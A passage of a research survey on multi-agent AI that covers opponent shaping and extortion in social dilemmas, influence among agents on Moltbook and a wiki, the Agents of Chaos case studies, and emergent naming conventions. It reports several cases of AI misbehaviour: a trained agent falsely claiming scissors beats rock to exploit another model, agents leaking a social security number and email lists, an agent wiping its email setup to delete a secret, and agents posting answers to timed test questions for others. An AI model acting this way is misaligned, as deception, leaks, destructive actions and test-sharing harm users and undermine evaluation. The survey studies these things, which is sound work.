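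*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removed these requirements. Its learning-aware agent sees the history of many consecutive games and updates its weights only after the whole series. The agent's "naive" co-players see only the current game and update after each batch of games. The learning-aware agent can therefore learn from experience how its actions change its co-players, without being told their learning rule.

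In exact calculations for the prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive ones. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Cooperation also emerged in groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but groups of only learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain this by two opposing pressures. Against naive learners, an agent can get more reward by steering them than by always defecting. Games against other learning-aware agents then push the agent away from extortion and towards cooperation.

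The same explanation accounts for why LOLA learners cooperated when they looked a few learning steps ahead, but tried to extort each other and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. With many steps, the simulated co-player moved so far from the real one that it behaved like a naive learner.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in a simple video game in which two agents pick apples and have to keep a river clean so that more apples grow. Each agent can briefly freeze the other. After training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly with each other and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods.

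### Cooperation from a varied pool of co-players

In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents would be naive and which would be learning-aware. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argued in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents that learn in context can be both. Such an agent adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner. Its weights also change slowly over many games, and through these changes it can learn to exploit the quick adaptation of others.

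Their agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated memory-one strategy. Each such strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer it from the moves.

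The agents were small recurrent networks, which read a history one step at a time. Weis and colleagues trained them with two algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the network expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which they introduced, trains a network to predict actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, the network simulates 15 rounds into the future to estimate the value *Q* of each option, then adjusts its original probability *p* for that option:

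new probability ∝ p × exp(βQ)

Here β sets how strongly the estimate affects the choice. Before the first phase, a PPI network learns from 200,000 games between random strategies. In each of the 30 phases, the agent plays with the new probabilities, and then the network is retrained on all the games so far.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate. The results are averages over ten runs, each with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements.

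To find out why, Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random strategies, and it learned to identify a new co-player's strategy and switch to the best response within a single game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, using the first agent's adaptation within the game to push it into unfair cooperation.

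Finally, two agents that had learned extortion in this way trained against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more as a game went on, and the weight updates reinforced this change until both were cooperative. Training with the mixed pool combines all these stages. Partway through this training, the learning agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later, but they mostly defected against random strategies that did not resemble tit for tat.

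The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 per round against its fixed co-player, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extortioner, but its irregular play looked more like a complicated trick than steady extortion. When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to defection.

Weis and colleagues also tested which parts of the set-up mattered by removing them in two versions, both of which ended in mutual defection. In the first, the agents trained only against another learner, without the random strategies. In the second, they kept the mixed pool but were told at the start of each game whom they faced, through either a random strategy's exact probabilities or a marker for another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to infer the other player's strategy, so it can defect against every learner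 and leave them no adaptation to exploit.

These two results show that variety and uncertainty both mattered, but do not prove that these led to cooperation through extortion. The agents may instead have learned to reciprocate from the random strategies that resembled tit for tat, then done the same with learners they could not tell apart from those strategies. That would also explain why both changes ended cooperation. Training two extortioners against each other gives better evidence for the extortion account, because no random strategies were present, but A2C was unreliable at that stage.

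### From small networks to LLM agents

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead to cooperation among agents built on large models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. For LLM agents, that conclusion depends on several premises:

1. They adapt to a co-player by moving towards the best response.
2. This adaptation makes them vulnerable to extortion.
3. The agents on both sides also keep learning across many games.
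4. They meet varied co-players and do not know in advance which kind they face.
5. The process works in other situations and with more than two players.

**Adaptation.** The networks of Weis and colleagues had fewer than 100,000 weights, judging by their dimensions, and had learned only this game. LLMs start with habits from their training, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that these habits differ between developers and generations of models. In *CoopEval* (2026), all the modern LLMs tested defected throughout in unmodified social dilemmas. A model that defects whatever its co-player does cannot be extorted or shaped by other agents. Many of the LLMs did cooperate once the researchers added mechanisms to support cooperation. The experimenter also supplied the planning procedure that led Kang's agents to cooperate.

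**Vulnerability.** Language models can be shaped while their weights are changing. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One agent, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, saw running totals of past outcomes and updated only after five games. Two ordinary learners playing each other ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each, but a shaper playing an ordinary learner averaged 3.96 while the learner averaged 0.10.

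The ordinary learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper first kept it cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. This may have worked because a learner that hardly ever defects gets little evidence that defecting would earn more. In the stag hunt, shaping helped both agents. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and an ordinary learner playing together averaged 3.96 each.

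These learners adapted by updating their weights, so the experiment does not show that a deployed LLM can be extorted through its context. The closest evidence comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025), which trained a Qwen 2.5 7B agent against GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights were fixed. In the game, Trust-and-Split, two players exchange messages and then claim shares of some coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values the coins ten times as much as the other player does.

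The trained agent's reward rose steadily while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. In some rounds, the agent held scissors against rock but claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted a smaller share. The agent successfully exploited a fixed model, but this may have worked because GPT-OSS-120B believed a false claim rather than because it learned from past rounds. GPT-OSS-120B also ran with low reasoning effort and might do better with more.

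**Continued learning.** Most deployed agents keep their weights fixed, so they resemble the fixed agent in the middle stage of Weis and colleagues' analysis more than the two that trained against each other. Anyone who can play against such an agent often enough can train another agent to exploit it, and the fixed agent can't update its weights in response. This could produce extortion without the mutual pressure that led to cooperation. Developers do train new versions, and external memory carries lessons between games, but no experiment described here has tested whether either can adequately replace continued weight updates on both sides.

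Training LLMs against each other is not enough to produce cooperation. Piche and colleagues trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three games, and every model became greedy, even those that began by cooperating. This matches the result for small networks trained only against another learner.

They then applied advantage alignment, a shaping method that is cheap enough for LLMs. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent's action at time *t* more likely in proportion to its advantage *A*ₜ, which measures how much better the result was than expected. If *B*ₜ is the co-player's advantage, the new method uses

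Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + γ³Aₜ₋₃ + …)

The sum in brackets covers every round before *t* and gives recent rounds more weight. Calling it *S*ₜ shortens the expression to *A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ*S*ₜ, where β sets the strength of the shaping term and γ is the per-round discount. The resulting behavior resembles tit for tat: actions that help the co-player become more likely when recent rounds went well for the agent (*S*ₜ is positive) and less likely when they went badly (*S*ₜ is negative).

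During training, the agents also played against stored earlier versions of themselves. The table shows the average reward over three runs when trained agents played each other. In the item-splitting game, players divide hats, books and balls without sending messages.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
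| Without the shaping term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still met their earlier selves. Some variety in co-players was therefore not enough to prevent greed. But an agent's earlier selves are probably much more alike than randomly generated strategies, so this does not refute Weis and colleagues. A direct test would train LLMs without a shaping term against a pool as varied as theirs.

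Uncertainty about the co-player may also be rarer among LLM agents. Many agents on GitHub have recognisable signatures, and Choi and colleagues found that models change their behaviour when the other model is identified. A name gives much less information than the exact probabilities Weis and colleagues supplied, so it might not have the same effect.

**Other games and more players.** Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a player can punish its co-player without affecting anyone else. If ten agents share a database and one overloads it, an agent that retaliates by doing the same also harms the other eight. Piche and colleagues covered a wider range of games, but all had two players.

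Another difficulty is that adaptation on both sides, which can create cooperation, can also destroy it when accidents happen. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) studied agents that infer each other's intentions when moves sometimes go wrong. If one agent mistakes an accident for hostility and retaliates, the other correctly recognises the retaliation as hostile and responds in kind. Two such agents could move from cooperation to lasting conflict, whereas a tit-for-tat co-player limited the damage because it held no beliefs that an accident could change.

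### Replication and reliability

No independent group appears to have replicated Weis and colleagues' result, with either small networks or LLMs. Several members of Weis's team also worked on the 2024 study by Meulemans and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

Piche and colleagues provide separate evidence that shaping can lead LLMs to cooperate. They trained agents with advantage alignment, froze their weights, and trained new agents against them. The new agents learned to cooperate with the frozen agents instead of exploiting them. But the method needs access to the other agent's rewards during training, which separate companies may be unwilling to share. It was also unreliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output.

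## What counts as an ecosystem of agents

In the shaping experiments, researchers chose each agent's opponents, rewards and training. Outside the laboratory, an agent may meet many others that different people set up for different purposes. An agent ecosystem is a set of separately directed agents that affect one another through a shared environment, with no single controller. This definition gives four tests:

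1. The agents have separate principals or goals. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.
2. They share an environment, such as a market, a code repository or a message board.
3. They influence one another, so what one agent does changes what others do later.
4. No single party assigns their tasks and decides what passes between them.

Agents with different owners can still be under central control. A firm could hire agents from ten companies and have one program direct them all. A large number of agents is also not enough to make an ecosystem, since the 30,000 agents Anthropic counted on its internal platform all worked for one company.

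The table applies the tests to four systems that people often describe in similar terms, and to a simple ecosystem.

| System | Separate principals or goals | Shared environment | Mutual influence | Single controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrated team | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate among copies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation of people | Only as written by the researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
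| Population trained by reinforcement learning | Often separate rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selling agents of rival firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In an orchestrated team, one controller creates the agents and gives each a part of the task, as when a coding agent starts one helper to search files and another to run tests. In a debate among copies, a program passes answers among several instances of a model for a few rounds and then collects a final answer. A simulation of people gives each agent a character to play. Generative Agents, for example, placed 25 characters in a virtual town. The characters had different goals, but the researchers wrote every goal. In a population trained by reinforcement learning, such as the one Weis and colleagues studied, the researcher sets the rewards and opponents, and the agents learn by changing their weights. Researchers can use all four to run experiments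 on how ecosystems behave, because they can control what each agent sees.

### How one agent's output becomes another's lesson

Ferrarotti and colleagues designed their model for independent agents that pursue their own goals and have no direct incentive to teach or learn from one another. The exchange function φ turns the agents' current states, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, into the information each agent receives. The learning function *f* then combines this information with the agent's own observations to give its next state. The information covers the agent's own actions, what it saw others do, and what it received from them.

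Suppose agents A, B and C work for three companies that import invoices from the same supplier. Each agent publishes its code, and B reads A's, C reads B's, and A reads C's. A has inferred from an invoice dated 31/01 that the supplier writes the day first. The others have seen only ambiguous dates such as 03/04.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has the rule "day first" | Has no rule | Has no rule |
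| 1 | Reads C's code, keeps its rule | Reads A's code, adopts the rule | Reads B's old code, still has no rule |
| 2 | Reads C's code, keeps its rule | Reads A's code, keeps the rule | Reads B's new code, adopts the rule |

After two steps, C has learned from A without opening A's code. At step 3, A will find its own rule in C's code and may mistake it for independent confirmation.

In this model, one agent influences another if changing the first agent's state at one step, while keeping everything else the same, would change the second agent's later state. A influences C because if A had wrongly concluded that the month comes first, C would have adopted that rule instead. Agents can also interact without influence, since φ may deliver thousands of posts to an agent whose *f* ignores them.

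Agents can also influence each other through prices. For example, three selling agents that charge 10, 10 and 13 for the same part might each move their price halfway towards the average of the other two.

| Step | A's price | B's price | C's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.75 | 10.75 | 11.50 |
| 2 | 10.94 | 10.94 | 11.13 |

C's high price raised the other two, and their low prices brought C's down, although no agent sent a message.

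The model does not specify how the environment itself changes. This matters when agents leave files behind, because a page can influence a reader long after its author has stopped running. One way to include such effects is to give the environment a state *s* of its own, which the agents change and from which they take their observations:

*s*(t+1) = *g*(*s*(t), *h*₁(t), …, *h*ₙ(t))

### Influence on Moltbook

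The agents on Moltbook, a message board for agents, share an environment and belong to many different owners. They run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a model to tools, memory files and a timer. When the timer activates an agent, the agent can read the board and decide whether to post, comment or vote. It is harder to establish whether the agents influence one another, because researchers can't rerun the board with one post removed. Instead, they compare what the agents did with what would be expected by chance.

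In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) converted posts from the board's first weeks into embeddings and used them in three tests. The first test compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts, for all agents with at least ten posts. The agents' subjects shifted only modestly and in no common direction, and the most active agents changed least.

The second test asked whether agents learned from votes. For each run of ten posts, the researchers found the average embedding of the 30 per cent with the highest scores and of the 30 per cent with the lowest. They then measured how the agent's next ten posts had moved relative to each:

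net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts)

If an agent's distance from its unpopular posts rose from 0.40 to 0.42 and its distance from its popular posts fell from 0.40 to 0.35, its net progress would be 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. On Moltbook, the net progress values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the scores.

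For the third test, Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were. Similarity changed about as much as it did for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not responded to. They call this pattern "interaction without influence".

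These tests would detect a lasting change in what an agent writes about, but not every kind of influence. An agent could pick up a useful command from another agent's post and use it for months while writing about the same subjects as before. The results are also little help in understanding what happens within a thread, where a comment is already a response to someone else's text.

A longer study, *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that groups could change even when their members did not. It used 100 days of data, with about 3.1 million posts, 1.7 million comments and 179,000 agents, and analysed 42 of the board's topical forums in detail. In 816 of 861 pairs of forums, vocabularies tended to grow further apart, though the trend was statistically significant in only 443 pairs. Posts within a forum became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike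 in eight.

Arrivals and departures alone can change a forum's language and so produce such differences, even if agents do not adopt their community's habits. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they joined, and agents whose posts were typical of a forum remained active longer. Agents that stayed a long time did not become more alike. Posts closer to a forum's average also received higher scores, which may have made them more visible, but this correlation does not show that votes caused agents to stay.

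Evidence on mood also suggests that agents have only a weak lasting influence on each other. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) reports that negative posts on Moltbook attracted more comments, but that replies to negative content were most often neutral. It also reports little sign of moods spreading from one day to the next.

Limited memory may explain some of this stability, because an agent that loads nothing from earlier sessions has little chance to change over several weeks, whatever it reads. The studies differ on how much memory the agents had. Li, Han and colleagues state that the agents did not appear to have explicit autobiographical memory, whereas Li, Li and Zhou list agent-level memory as one of Moltbook's distinguishing features. OpenClaw provides memory files, so how much an agent remembered probably depended on how its owner set it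 up.

### How much people steered the agents

Early press coverage treated Moltbook posts about machine consciousness, a new religion and hostility to humans as signs of what agents do by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) challenged this using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks. Li's method relies on the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent. If an agent posts on its own schedule, the gaps between its posts should be fairly even. A person can prompt it at any time, which would make the gaps less even.

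Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.30. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which he interpreted as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.0, which he interpreted as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

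However, irregular posting is weak evidence that a human is involved. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may act off schedule because someone mentioned it, a request failed and ran again, or its owner's laptop shut down. An agent can also wake on time and decide not to post.

An agent that posts regularly isn't necessarily acting independently either. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook. Each agent ran about 400 sessions in a week, usually one every 20 minutes. In every session, the agents had to complete the same seven-step checklist, starting with checking notifications and replying to comments. Nobody needed to prompt each post, but a person had decided much of the agents' behaviour in advance.

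Li checked his method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to reconnect. Among authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. He inferred that agents that people were actively running returned first. But he also reports a high share of regular posters over the first few days after the restart, which he attributes to scheduled agents needing no manual reconfiguration and returning before people did. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown does not clearly support the method.

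His finding that none of six widely shared themes began with a clearly regular poster is also weaker than it sounds. He could classify only four of the six originators by timing, and about 85 per cent of all classifiable authors were not regular posters, so four authors picked at random would include no regular poster about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

Li gives other evidence of human control. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, or 88 agents per account. A flaw also reportedly let people post directly as any agent. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments, almost all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests coordinated scripts.

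If many owners each direct their own agent, the agents still have separate principals, much as employees of different firms can follow instructions and still trade with each other. If one person runs hundreds of accounts, those accounts count as one participant for this test. A post written directly by a person may influence agents, but it is not evidence of how agents behave.

Moltbook therefore meets the definition only in part. It had many owners and no one directing all the agents, but far fewer separate participants than it appeared to have. In Li's data, only 1.09 per cent of the links from one agent to another also went both ways, meaning that each had commented on the other's posts, compared with the 20 to 30 per cent he gives as typical of human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) adds that a network's overall shape cannot show that its members interact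 socially, because the short chains of links typical of human networks also arise in systems with no real social exchange.

### A wiki with one operator

Influence was much stronger in an unplanned case. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, AI agents made about 15,000 edits to a few small German wikis. OpenAI was testing the agents on timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate, agents that had reached later questions wrote down the questions and their answers so that other agents on the same task could prepare. Each agent worked for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards.

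In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test questions. The wiki's records kept each page as it stood before every edit, along with the list of recent changes, so the researchers could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have seen.

When agents added to a page they had not edited before, they chose among pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 edits. Once a page had a few authors, having more made agents only slightly more likely to choose it, so recent visibility mattered more than past popularity.

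Agents also copied wording. In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page took one form of a word or symbol, while most recent uses across the wiki took another. The agent used the page's form in 72 per cent of these cases. The model's own habits cannot easily explain this, because the preferred form varied from page to page. Agents on the same page often had the same task, which might account for some of the similarity. De Marzo and colleagues also acknowledge that the records do not show what each agent read.

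The contrast with Moltbook may be partly due to what the researchers measured. Li, Li and Zhou looked for lasting shifts in subject matter, whereas De Marzo and colleagues looked at an agent's immediate choices. In-context learning is more likely to produce immediate effects than lasting ones, because the text an agent has just read is in its context but may be gone a week later. The wiki agents also had a reason to use what others had written, since it could help them pass a test. An agent whose instructions give it a fixed personality has less reason to change.

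The wiki is a borderline ecosystem. The agents shared an environment and strongly influenced one another, and nobody directed their exchanges. But one company ran all the agents, and those on the same task had the same goal, even though each had its own test to pass. The common owner matters less than the absence of direction when studying how behaviour develops among agents, but it matters a great deal for questions of responsibility, because the company could have stopped every agent.

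### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, a much smaller study, looks more closely at how agents and people interact. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited 20 AI researchers to interact with six named OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February 2026, including by trying to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. They could communicate by email and on Discord, a chat service, with their owners, other people and, in some cases, one another.

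The eleven case studies document failures but don't estimate how often they occur. In one, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its local email setup, but the message remained on the provider's server. In another, Ash gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked for the whole message. Other cases involved false identities, services made unavailable, and unsafe practices passing from one agent to another.

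The case most relevant to mutual influence began by accident, when two agents kept answering each other because a person was prompting them to continue every few messages. Their owner thought they were in an endless loop, panicked and shut one down. After the person's role came to light, the researchers decided to try to create a real loop.

In their fourth attempt, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a new question. The February 2026 version of *Agents of Chaos* says the exchange had lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing. The online version by Shapira and colleagues says it lasted about an hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped the scheduled jobs that kept it going. The shorter figure is more credible because the online version links to the logs and explains how the exchange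 ended. Nine days would also mean fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, very little for two agents in continuous conversation.

Within an hour, the exchange had taken a direction that the researcher had not specified. The agents began with a question about coordination, then designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a reusable skill. Each message served as input for the next, as in the formal model, and the saved skill could affect later work.

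Ash also influenced an agent outside the laboratory without needing to message it directly. After the incident with the secret, Ash's owner asked it to post a summary of the previous day. Ash described the incident on Moltbook, and an outside agent then added Ash to a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without permission.

Still, people started most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction. OpenClaw let the agents schedule their own work, but they rarely did so without instructions and often asked for detailed guidance even when told to act independently. The experiment resembles a small ecosystem because it involved more than one owner and a shared environment, and the agents influenced one another. But the researchers started many of the interactions to provoke failures, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would affect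 one another in ordinary use.

### The objection about missing autonomy

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that many systems described as multi-agent lack the features that defined the term in earlier research. In that research, an agent responds to its environment, takes initiative, and competes or cooperates with others whose goals it can reason about. La Malfa and colleagues accept that language models can respond and take initiative, but object that developers train most models separately to answer users, then give them roles through prompts and make them interact through an orchestrator. Their apparent cooperation may just be a workflow that a programmer wrote.

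They also point out that real agents act at different times. One may receive new data before it has finished with the old, or change a file while another is reading it. They surveyed work from 2022 to 2025 and found only 22 publications that explicitly modelled or discussed such asynchronous interaction, while one list of articles in the field has more than 1,400 entries. Most systems ran their agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel.

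The objection is convincing for orchestrated teams and debates among copies. A successful team with one controller shows little about what agents with different owners would do to one another. Defenders of these systems reply that central workflows are enough to coordinate complex tasks. They may well be right, but their argument is about how to build useful software.

Moltbook and the wiki are different because agents there arrived at their own times and no workflow decided who would read what. But parts of the objection still apply: two-way contact was rare on Moltbook, which supports the doubt about social interaction, and some agents kept asking their owners for guidance, which supports the doubt about autonomy.

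Agents can form an ecosystem without this kind of autonomy. An agent that closely follows its owner's instructions can still change a price that a competitor's agent responds to. Agents can also influence one another without understanding each other's goals. The wiki agents could copy the wording on a page without knowing who had written it or why. Social training might make agents better at negotiating or working together, but they can affect one another without it.

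La Malfa and colleagues make a stronger case for better measurement. They examined more than 60 papers that mentioned emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that the members do not show alone, and found that only a few defined clear ways to measure it. Most described whatever the researchers found striking. Researchers who do this on Moltbook could easily mistake a person's post for an agent's idea, or conclude that a forum's members had changed their behaviour when different agents had joined or left. Li, Li and Zhou used shuffled votes and randomly chosen posts, which offer some protection against such errors. A stronger test would be to choose at random which agents see a message, then compare their behaviour with that of the agents who don't see it.

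## Conventions and accumulated knowledge in agent populations

Controlling what agents can see is also a good way to test whether a population has learned something together. A population's behaviour can change while every member's weights stay fixed. This can happen because members' contexts change as they see what the others do. It can also happen because the membership changes, as on Moltbook, where agents whose posts suited a forum stayed active longer, or because the environment changes, as when agents leave files for others to read.

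Agents can also behave alike without copying one another, because copies of one model start with the same habits. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a group of 30 agents, all started at the same time, in which 18 gave a branch of their code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The same model in nearly the same context tends to produce the same name, so the agents had no need to copy it.

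### Evidence of group learning

The table defines three things that a group might develop, with the evidence that would separate each from a shared starting bias.

| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Each agent keeps a choice because it expects the others to keep it | Identical groups settle on different choices in different runs, and agents switch when enough others do |
| Cultural transmission | Behaviour or knowledge passes from one agent to another | The resemblance between agents disappears when researchers block the channel between them |
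| Accumulation | Later agents build on earlier work and achieve more than they could from scratch | Later agents do better than newcomers with the same resources but no access to the earlier work |

Suppose ten agents all write dates with the year first. This is a shared bias if each would do so alone, and a convention if each would change its format when the others did. If a newcomer picks up the format from their files, that is transmission. Knowledge has accumulated only if later agents use those files to do something they could not have done without them.

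### The naming game

The naming game is an older model of how speakers settle on a word for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In their standard setup, 24 agents, all copies of one model, chose from ten letters. At each step, a program drew two agents at random, and each named a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

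Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, with both choices and the payoff, and its total score over them. The program shuffled the list of letters every time so that no letter benefited from always coming first. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds with a single partner, "Player 2", and did not mention a population, so an agent had a reason to match its partner but none to seek agreement across the group.

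A match earns 100 and a mismatch loses 50, so two agents that choose at random among ten letters have an expected payoff of 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35. Once everyone uses the same letter, every interaction earns 100. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on one letter by about population round 15, a unit of time adjusted for the number of agents. Groups built on Llama 2 took longer. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly took over. In further runs with Llama 3, groups of up to 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters reached agreement at a similar speed.

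### Three rounds by hand

A smaller version with two letters, Q and M, is simple enough to follow step by step. Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after each likely history, and the example below uses those frequencies for four invented agents.

| Round | Pair | Choices | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Q and M | −50 each |
| 1 | C and D | M and M | +100 each |
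| 2 | A and C | M and M | +100 each |
| 2 | B and D | Q and M | −50 each |
| 3 | A and D | M and Q | −50 each |
| 3 | B and C | M and M | +100 each |

In the first round, the agents have no history, and the model chooses M 50.8 per cent of the time. In the second round, A has played Q against M, so it switches to M with probability 0.951. B has played M against Q and switches to Q with probability 0.995. C and D both played M, and each repeats it with probability 0.990.

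In the third round, A and C are almost certain to play M, because M has just worked for them. D played M in round 2 while its partner played Q, so D switches to Q with probability 0.841. B has failed once with each letter and goes back to M with probability 0.848. C is now the only agent that has matched every time, with 300 points against 0 for each of the others. Three of the four agents are using M, although none has tried to lead the group.

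### A bias that appears only in the group

If the letters in B's history had been swapped, a model that treated both letters alike would have gone back to Q with probability 0.848. Llama 3.1 did so with a probability of only 0.451. This difference has little effect on one agent, but it recurs in every pair. Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of choosing M was 0.508 in the first interaction, 0.487 in the second and 0.563 in the third. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias because an agent with no history shows no significant preference for either letter.

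M became the common letter in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and all 40 with Llama 3.1, in 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and in 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude result is weak evidence of a bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Identical groups of Claude agents ended with different letters, which is good evidence of a convention.

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 showed the reverse. Without testing agents alone, it is hard to tell whether a group that always settles on M does so because its members already prefer M. Results varied more with other letters. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 of the 40 runs. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already overwhelmingly preferred before their first interaction. That agreement came from a shared starting bias, though it looked the same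 as agreement formed through interaction.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a group held to its letter by filling every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter and then having some agents use the other letter in every interaction. They counted the old choice as overturned once 95 per cent of recent interactions were successful again. The table shows how many committed agents this took.

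| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, so universal use of Q was never a stable convention for them. In a Llama 2 group, committed agents had to be a majority, two-thirds of the group, to overturn M. No single threshold fits the models. Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of about 25 per cent. The Llama 3 figures are less certain than the rest because they come from three runs instead of ten, with a memory of only three interactions.

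A small minority can succeed because other agents meet its members often. With five committed agents in a group of 24, each ordinary agent meets one of them in 5 of every 23 interactions on average. The chance that it has met at least one in its last five interactions is 1 − (18/23)⁵, or about 71 per cent. Most ordinary agents therefore have a recent failure in memory, and some of them may try the new letter on one another. The short memory probably helps the minority, since five interactions are enough to erase all record of the old agreement. An agent whose notes recorded hundreds of successful matches might keep using the old letter for longer.

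These models date from 2023 and 2024, every group contained copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. The agents also earned points for matching, which may be essential. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), 25 agents shared a canvas on which each controlled a grid of 20 by 20 pixels. Each could see the whole canvas and was instructed to do something together with the others. The agents drew elaborate patterns of their own and explained them at length, but no common pattern appeared. They had no reward for agreeing and far more than ten options, and either difference could explain the result.

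Agreement can also be limited to one situation. Six long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) wrote in similar styles when they chatted on Discord, but their self-directed writing became more distinct between early April and mid-May. The shared style may have been a convention, or each agent may have matched the messages it was answering.

### Cooperation across generations

Cooperation, unlike agreeing on a letter, often requires an agent to give something up. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether cooperation could build up as agents passed advice to their successors. The models used are now old, so the study is useful mainly for its method and for a problem that later work has taken up.

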